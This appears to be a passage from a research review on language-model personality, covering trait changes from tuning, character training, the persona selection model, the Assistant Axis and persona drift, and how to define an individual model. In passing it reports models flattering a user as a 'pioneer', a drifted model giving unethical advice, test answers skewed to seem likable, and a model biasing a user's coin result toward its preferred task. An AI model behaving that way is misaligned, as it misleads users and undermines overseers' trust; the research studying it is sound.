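Part of the reason may be that tuned models respond more strongly to obvious wording. Song and colleagues found that the value an item was meant to measure explained 42% of the variation in the base models' answers and 61% in the tuned models'. When they reworded the items to make the values less obvious, it explained about 45% for both. They found no such consistent pattern for the Big Five, so the result may apply only to values.

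#### Which stage matters

In *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable*, Salecha reports a conjecture that flattering answers come from the last stage of training, when people choose the replies they prefer. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, by Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), provides relevant data. They created TRAIT, the test that Tice and colleagues later used. It has 8,000 questions about what to do in a situation, each with two options that show a high level of a trait and two that show a low level. The score is the percentage of high choices. They tested Llama 2 7B, a version of it with supervised tuning (Tulu 2), and that same version after preference tuning.

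A classifier was also trained to count examples of high and low levels of each trait in the tuning data. A positive balance means there are more high examples than low ones.

| Trait | Change after supervised tuning | Balance in that data | Change after preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | +22.9 | 0.80 | +0.6 |
| Conscientiousness | +10.4 | 2.70 | −0.8 |
| Extraversion | −22.9 | −1.56 | +1.6 |
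| Neuroticism | −16.5 | −0.17 | +2.7 |
| Openness | −8.2 | −31.07 | −0.1 |
| Psychopathy | −49.8 | −0.26 | −1.4 |
| Machiavellianism | −35.4 | −0.01 | +0.6 |
| Narcissism | −37.7 | 0.09 | +0.2 |

Nearly all of the change happened during supervised tuning, which counts against the conjecture, at least for this model. The sign of the balance matches the direction of change for seven of the eight traits, but the size of the balance doesn't match the size of the change at all. Openness had by far the most lopsided data but changed the least.

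The 49.8-point fall in psychopathy is also less dramatic than it looks, because the base model had been choosing psychopathic options about half the time or more, and random choices would give 50%. Tuning may mainly have taught the model to answer such questions sensibly. The small changes during preference tuning don't show that this stage is weak, because the preference data was almost perfectly balanced on every trait.

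Openness fell here but rose in Han and colleagues' study. The two tests measure different things, so a tuned model may describe itself as curious and still recommend the safe option.

### Training a chosen character

Developers also train character deliberately, and Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a method that anyone can use. They applied it to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, with 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. The method has three steps:

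1. The researchers write a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease".
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts while following the constitution. The model in training answers the same prompts without it. Preference tuning then makes the first kind of reply more likely and the second less likely.
3. The trained model writes 10,000 descriptions of itself and 2,000 conversations with itself. Supervised tuning on these texts adds details that the constitution left out.

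The main part of the loss in the second step is

loss = −log σ(β × [Δ_c − Δ_r])

Here Δ_c and Δ_r are the changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected replies since training began, σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x), and β was 0.1. At the start both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply's log-probability has risen by 2 and the rejected reply's has fallen by 3, the loss is −log σ(0.5), or 0.47. Every pair here favours the same character, unlike the balanced data in Lee and colleagues' study, so whether this kind of training changes a profile can depend on the data.

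#### How well the character holds

Maiya and colleagues tested whether the character had become the default by telling the models to stop any role-play and answer as their real selves. They then used a classifier to identify the character from each reply. It was most accurate on models trained to have a character. Models given a character only through a system message often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. The classifier did well on steered Llama and Gemma models but poorly on steered Qwen models.

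In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply and the trained model continued after the request "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 scores were higher after all three training steps than after the second step alone: .95 versus .79 for Llama, .86 versus .66 for Qwen, and .95 versus .84 for Gemma. The self-descriptions therefore seem to help.

Both tests mainly detect style. Sarcasm in a refusal is easy to recognise, but it doesn't change the decision to refuse. The results are therefore good evidence that training can replace a default manner, but weaker evidence about a model's decisions.

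Maiya and colleagues also measured which traits a model prefers to show. They gave it two adjectives from a list of about 150, told it to adopt one without saying which, and had GLM 4.5 Air guess from the reply which one it had chosen. Before training, the three models' rankings of the adjectives correlated at .44 on average. Qwen was more methodical and formal, Llama more colloquial, and Gemma more excitable. After training with the loving constitution, the correlation was .87.

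GLM 4.5 Air also wrote the preferred replies, so it may have been unusually good at recognizing its own version of a loving assistant. Maiya and colleagues accept that model judges can make the results circular, and recommend human raters and other judges. All three models are also small.

### How far the effects spread

Evidence from 2026 conflicts on whether such training changes behavior beyond its examples. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tuned models on a few psychological questionnaire items and found that the dark character also appeared outside those items. Tice and colleagues found that training models on stories about virtuous AI companions reduced bad choices in high-stakes scenarios much less than training them on documents about similar scenarios.

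One possible reason is that a questionnaire item names a trait directly, while most of a story's words describe plot and setting. The studies also used different models and kinds of training, so they can't settle the question. *Persona cartography charting language model personality* adapts Maiya and colleagues' method to the Big Five, with a separate set of added weights for each trait. Checking whether changing one trait leaves the other four unchanged would help show how precisely training can set a profile.

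### Data, tuning, size and architecture

The strongest experimental evidence is for the effects of tuning. Matched pairs show that tuning changes models' self-descriptions, and the differently tuned versions of Mistral 7B show that one base model can produce assistants that behave differently. Tice and colleagues' models show that pretraining text matters too, but its effect on the Big Five looks small so far. These experiments don't explain particular differences between released models, such as why Qwen is formal and Llama colloquial. Explaining those would require the tuning data, which most developers keep private.

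The effect of size is harder to isolate, because developers usually train larger models on more text and may tune them differently. Larger models answer more consistently, but they don't necessarily have a different character. *MTI* (2026) measured the behaviour of ten models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and found that temperament was independent of size. But with ten models, a correlation has to reach about .63 to be significant, and none of the models was large.

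There is no good evidence that architecture determines which character a model has. Maiya and colleagues used the same constitution to train three models from different developers and with different designs, and the models' preferences moved close together. Architecture could still affect how easily a model takes on a character.

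## What a next-token predictor's personality could be

Training can make a model write like a warm assistant or a sarcastic one, but researchers disagree about whether that gives the model a personality. Suppose a model answers "agree" to the statement "I like to go to parties". It has never been to a party, so the answer can't be an ordinary report of its habits. The model could be imitating what people write, playing a character, expressing a trait of the trained assistant, or showing part of a wider pattern in its behaviour. What an extraversion score measures depends on which of these is right.

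### Text that resembles a person's answers

On the most sceptical account, the model has produced a word that a person might write there, and nothing more. Four months before their study of 244 models, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, took six characteristics that psychologists use to define personality traits and compared them with published Big Five results for models. They judged that models fully meet none of the six:

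- Traits are internal. Some studies find coherent patterns in a model's answers, but others find that the patterns change with the test format.
- Traits are fairly stable over time. Repeated tests have often given similar scores, but one study found limited stability and others didn't report test-retest reliability.
- Traits hold across situations. Models' scores change with the wording of the prompt, the assigned persona and the conversation partner.
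- Traits distinguish individuals. Most models share one socially desirable profile.
- Traits influence and predict behaviour. The results for models are mixed.
- Traits are a suitable summary of behaviour. Items such as "I leave my belongings around" don't apply to a chatbot, and neither does the item about parties.

"Not fully met" is a weak conclusion. The evidence on three of the six criteria (internal causes, stability over time and behaviour) is mixed or inconclusive, not negative. People don't fully meet the criteria either, since their broad traits only weakly predict single acts.

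Stability over time is also a less informative test for models than for people, who can change. A downloaded model's weights stay fixed, so at temperature 0 it will give the same answer to the same question about parties next year. Consistency across situations is a better test for a model, but answers that change under a persona prompt are poor evidence of inconsistency, since an actor who plays a hermit may still love parties. A changed answer is stronger evidence against a trait when the researcher has only reworded the question.

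The last criterion is a problem for the Big Five, but not for the idea that models have traits. Zierahn and colleagues accept this and suggest that models may have stable characteristics of their own, such as how strictly they follow instructions, that meet all six criteria. Other critics argue that a model's answers mainly reflect a probability distribution over words. That is true of everything a model writes, including its correct answers to mathematics problems, so we can't use it to decide whether the distribution contains a lasting pattern.

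### A model that plays characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a language model, unlike an actor, has no personality of its own to return to after playing a character, because "it is role-play all the way down". In their account, a chatbot's prompt works like the opening of a script. It describes a character, and the model continues with what that character would plausibly write. If the prompt describes a sociable student and the model answers "agree" on a personality questionnaire, that is the student's answer.

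Many characters fit the beginning of a conversation, and each new sentence rules some of them out. The model doesn't choose one in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of 20 questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits, so it can't have picked one at the start.

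This makes a model's "own" score ambiguous. Suppose 60% of the characters that fit a questionnaire prompt love parties and answer 5 to an item about them, while the other 40% prefer to stay home and answer 2. The most likely answer is 5 and the expected answer is 3.8, which describes neither kind of character. Now suppose the party lovers agree with "Start conversations" 90% of the time and the others 20% of the time. If this second item is asked in a separate conversation, the model will agree 62% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2). If the two items share a conversation, it will agree 90% of the time after a 5 and 20% of the time after a 2. Each conversation would then seem to reveal a definite personality, but another conversation could reveal a different one.

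*Simulators* (janus, 2022) compares the model to the laws of physics and the characters to things that move according to those laws. The model can continue the lines of a party lover and a hermit in the same scene, and has no preference about which of them gets their way. Janus also rejects the idea of a hidden actor who enjoys playing roles. An actor that cared about predicting text would probably steer conversations towards text that is easier to predict. But in pretraining, the model's output never affects the text it has to predict next, so the training gives it no reason to develop such preferences.

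These arguments are strongest for base models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies and training rewards some of them, so janus's argument doesn't carry over directly. Shanahan and colleagues also wrote mainly about base models. They concede that later training may blur the line between the model and its characters, though they still think role-play usefully describes tuned models. But if a tuned model answers as much the same helpful assistant in 99 out of 100 new conversations, it seems reasonable to ask what that assistant is like.

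### The assistant as a default character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, agree that a language model plays characters. The three Anthropic researchers argue that training after the base stage selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the chatbot behaves. In the formal statement of *The persona selection model*, each training example counts as evidence about the character. For a message x and a reply y, this amounts to Bayes' rule:

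P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

If a warm assistant and a curt one are equally likely at first, and each training reply is twice as probable from the warm one, the probability of the warm assistant rises to 67% after one reply and 97% after five. The text of a conversation also counts as evidence, so under this theory a prompt can still change the Assistant's character.

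This may explain the answer about parties. Many of the characters in the training text are human, so the Assistant may inherit human traits that make no sense for software. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its reply referred to "our ancestors". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

The theory also explains some odd effects of training. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it sometimes claimed that the United States had 38 states. The two behaviours have little in common except that a nineteenth-century person would show both.

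The theory is hard to refute, though. Marks and colleagues count human-like behaviour as support and suggest that many inhuman mistakes, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicting itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8, come from poor simulation of the Assistant. They may be right, but a theory that can explain both kinds of behaviour after the fact needs to be tested on predictions made in advance.

One experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the Assistant character doesn't fully explain the model's preferences. They wrote a message in which the user would pose a probability problem if a coin came up heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then completed the user's sentence about the result, writing "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while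 its base model was usually close to even. If only the Assistant had preferences, they shouldn't affect the coin result in the user's message. The researchers discuss several possibilities, from a neutral simulator to an alien agent that uses the Assistant as a mask, and remain unsure how much the character explains.

#### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default character in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role, and found the main directions along which the roles differed. In all three models, the leading direction ran from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The roles' positions along this direction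 were similar across models, with correlations above .92.

They then located the models' ordinary replies, written with no role assigned. On a scale where the two most extreme roles sit at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was .03 from one end of the leading direction and .27 to .50 from the nearest end of each of the next nine. It is therefore extreme in how little it resembles a bard or a ghost, but not on the other nine directions.

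The method may have contributed to this result. Some of the averages came from replies in which the model only partly took on a role and still called itself an AI. A direction that separates those replies from full role-play would have the Assistant near one end. Repeating the analysis with only full role-play would show how much the partial replies affected the result.

The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default replies minus the average for full role-play. In two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, steering towards the Assistant end made self-descriptions more agreeable, which suggests that the Assistant character draws on helpful people in the pretraining text. With the same steering, the base version of Gemma also described itself less often as outgoing or energetic. For Gemma, at least, becoming more like the Assistant might make it less likely to answer "agree"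 to the party item.

The default characters also differed somewhat. The traits closest to the Assistant included "calm" and "methodical" in Gemma, "pensive" and "meticulous" in Qwen, and "patient" and "diplomatic" in Llama. These are among each model's five closest traits out of 240, so they give an impression of each character but don't measure how much the characters differ.

#### When models leave the default

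Lu and colleagues tested how well the default holds by running 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other AI models playing the users. All three models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept them near the default. Emotional confessions, demands to describe inner experience and requests to write in a particular voice tended to move them away.

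Much of what Lu and colleagues call "persona drift" may be a response to what the user has just written, rather than the gradual loss of character the name suggests. The user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Models can also return to the Assistant's usual range. In one conversation, Qwen played a corrupt information broker and gave unethical advice. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, it was back in that range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

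People behave differently with a grieving friend than with a colleague, so some change between situations is compatible with having a personality. But the changes in these models could be extreme. In a conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen answered cautiously at first but ended by calling the user, whose family was worried, a pioneer of a new kind of mind.

The farther a model's first reply was from the Assistant end, the more likely its second reply was to answer a harmful question, with correlations of .39 to .52. But position on the axis doesn't identify the new character. Angel and demon characters were about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demons gave more harmful answers.

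To test whether the axis controls such behaviour, Lu and colleagues kept the models' activations along it from falling below a level typical of the Assistant. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned the model a bad character, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

It isn't clear where a model is on the axis when it fills in a personality questionnaire. Giving a single number is a small, well-defined task, which should keep the model near its default. But the items are also about feelings and inner life, topics that tend to move it away. Researchers could check by recording the activations during the test. They would also need to test newer models, because none of the three was a frontier model or reasoned before answering.

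### A trait as a pattern of behaviour

A researcher can also ignore what produces the text and study only what the model does. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, define a trait this way, without reference to internal states. They choose a range of prompts and a measure m that turns the model's replies into a score. The model has the trait s to the extent that its scores stay close to s:

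mean of (m − s)² = variance of m + (mean of m − s)²

Suppose a researcher asks a model about parties in many different ways, and m is the share of its answers that favour them. If m averages .90 over repeated samples, with a standard deviation of .05, its mean squared deviation from a trait of .90 is .0025. Its mean squared deviation from a trait of 1 is .0125, because the model is also less favourable to parties than a trait of 1 implies.

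So far, the researcher has shown only that the model tends to agree with statements about parties. To call it sociable, they would also need to show that:

- it disagrees with statements such as "I avoid parties"
- it behaves sociably in other tasks, for example by keeping conversations going or suggesting company to users with a free evening
- the pattern holds for prompts that the researcher didn't use to find it
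- it is more sociable than other models, if the trait is supposed to set it apart

These tests don't require evidence about feelings, but they are still demanding. The studies of behaviour found little sign that Big Five scores would pass the second one.

A model's scores can be consistent partly because they are near the end of a scale, where they have little room to vary. In one experiment, Ward and colleagues repeatedly asked models 100 yes-or-no questions and counted the answers that expressed anti-LGBTQ sentiment. GPT-4 had the lowest and most consistent score, but some of that consistency may come from this limit, as with the larger models in Tosato and colleagues' study.

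Ward and colleagues also found that a model's truthfulness and harmfulness could stay steady throughout a conversation in some contexts but mirrored its earlier behaviour in others. If a model agrees with "I like parties" mainly because it agreed with the previous statement, its answer reflects the conversation more than a lasting trait.

Under a behavioural definition of traits, answering consistently is not enough to make a model extraverted. The five models in Meyer and colleagues' study that gave the same number to all 300 items were perfectly consistent, but only in repeating a number. A more serious problem is that the definition covers only the prompts someone has chosen. Two models could give identical answers to every question about parties and then behave very differently late in an emotional conversation. Ward and colleagues accept that consistency on multiple-choice questions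 may not carry over to other settings. Activations can help because they may show when a model is about to depart from its usual pattern.

### What counts as one individual

Before calling a model consistent, a researcher has to decide which answers come from the same individual. For example, if Llama agrees with the party item in one conversation and disagrees in another, the answers are inconsistent only if the same individual gave both.

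| What counts as one individual | What the two answers show |
|---|---|
| The weights | One individual is inconsistent |
| The weights with a system prompt | One inconsistent individual if the prompts were the same, two individuals if they differed |
| One conversation | Two individuals have different tastes |

Philosophers have the same problem when they ask where a model's mind would be, if it had one. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the options. David Chalmers rejects the weights because they are an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and can produce very different behaviour. A particular computer is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may move between data centres and one chip may serve many conversations at once. Chalmers prefers the thread, or whole conversation, even if the company switches to another model halfway through.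 The announcement of Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture* describes his view that people talk to virtual entities with "quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires".

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) also places the individual in the conversation. It argues that a character has a mind if its psychological patterns let people predict its behaviour accurately and robustly. On this view, the language model only runs the character, so it doesn't matter whether one model or several produced the text. The traits would belong to the role, which responds directly to the idea that role-play leaves nobody to have them.

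The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists through a conversation, because he thinks little more than the transcript connects one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model stores intermediate results for every token and uses them later. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token, it has 64,000 links to earlier text (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 tokens), each carrying 128 numbers. That is a much richer connection than a transcript, but the same weights could recompute all of those numbers from the transcript, so the numbers add no information beyond the weights and the transcript.

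For these reasons, Beckmann and Butlin favour identifying the individual with one model in one conversation over identifying it with the thread, but they also take seriously identifying it with a persona within a conversation or with a persona of the model. The last of these is the closest match for a default profile, which is supposed to describe Llama's usual assistant rather than a single chat.

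The definition of an individual also affects the statistics. Suppose 3% of the variation in answers comes from differences between weights, 40% from system prompts, 30% from separate conversations with the same prompt, and the rest from variation within conversations. Differences between individuals then account for 3% of the variation if an individual is a set of weights, 43% if it is the weights with a system prompt, and 73% if it is a conversation. The same data could fail Zierahn and colleagues' test of individual differences under the first definition and pass it under the third. However, a trait also has to last, and many conversations end within minutes.

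For someone building a product, it is more useful to measure the personality of the weights together with the product's system prompt. One company might set up Llama as a party planner and another as a tax adviser. The two could give opposite answers to the questionnaire item "I like to go to parties", and Llama's default profile might not describe either of them.
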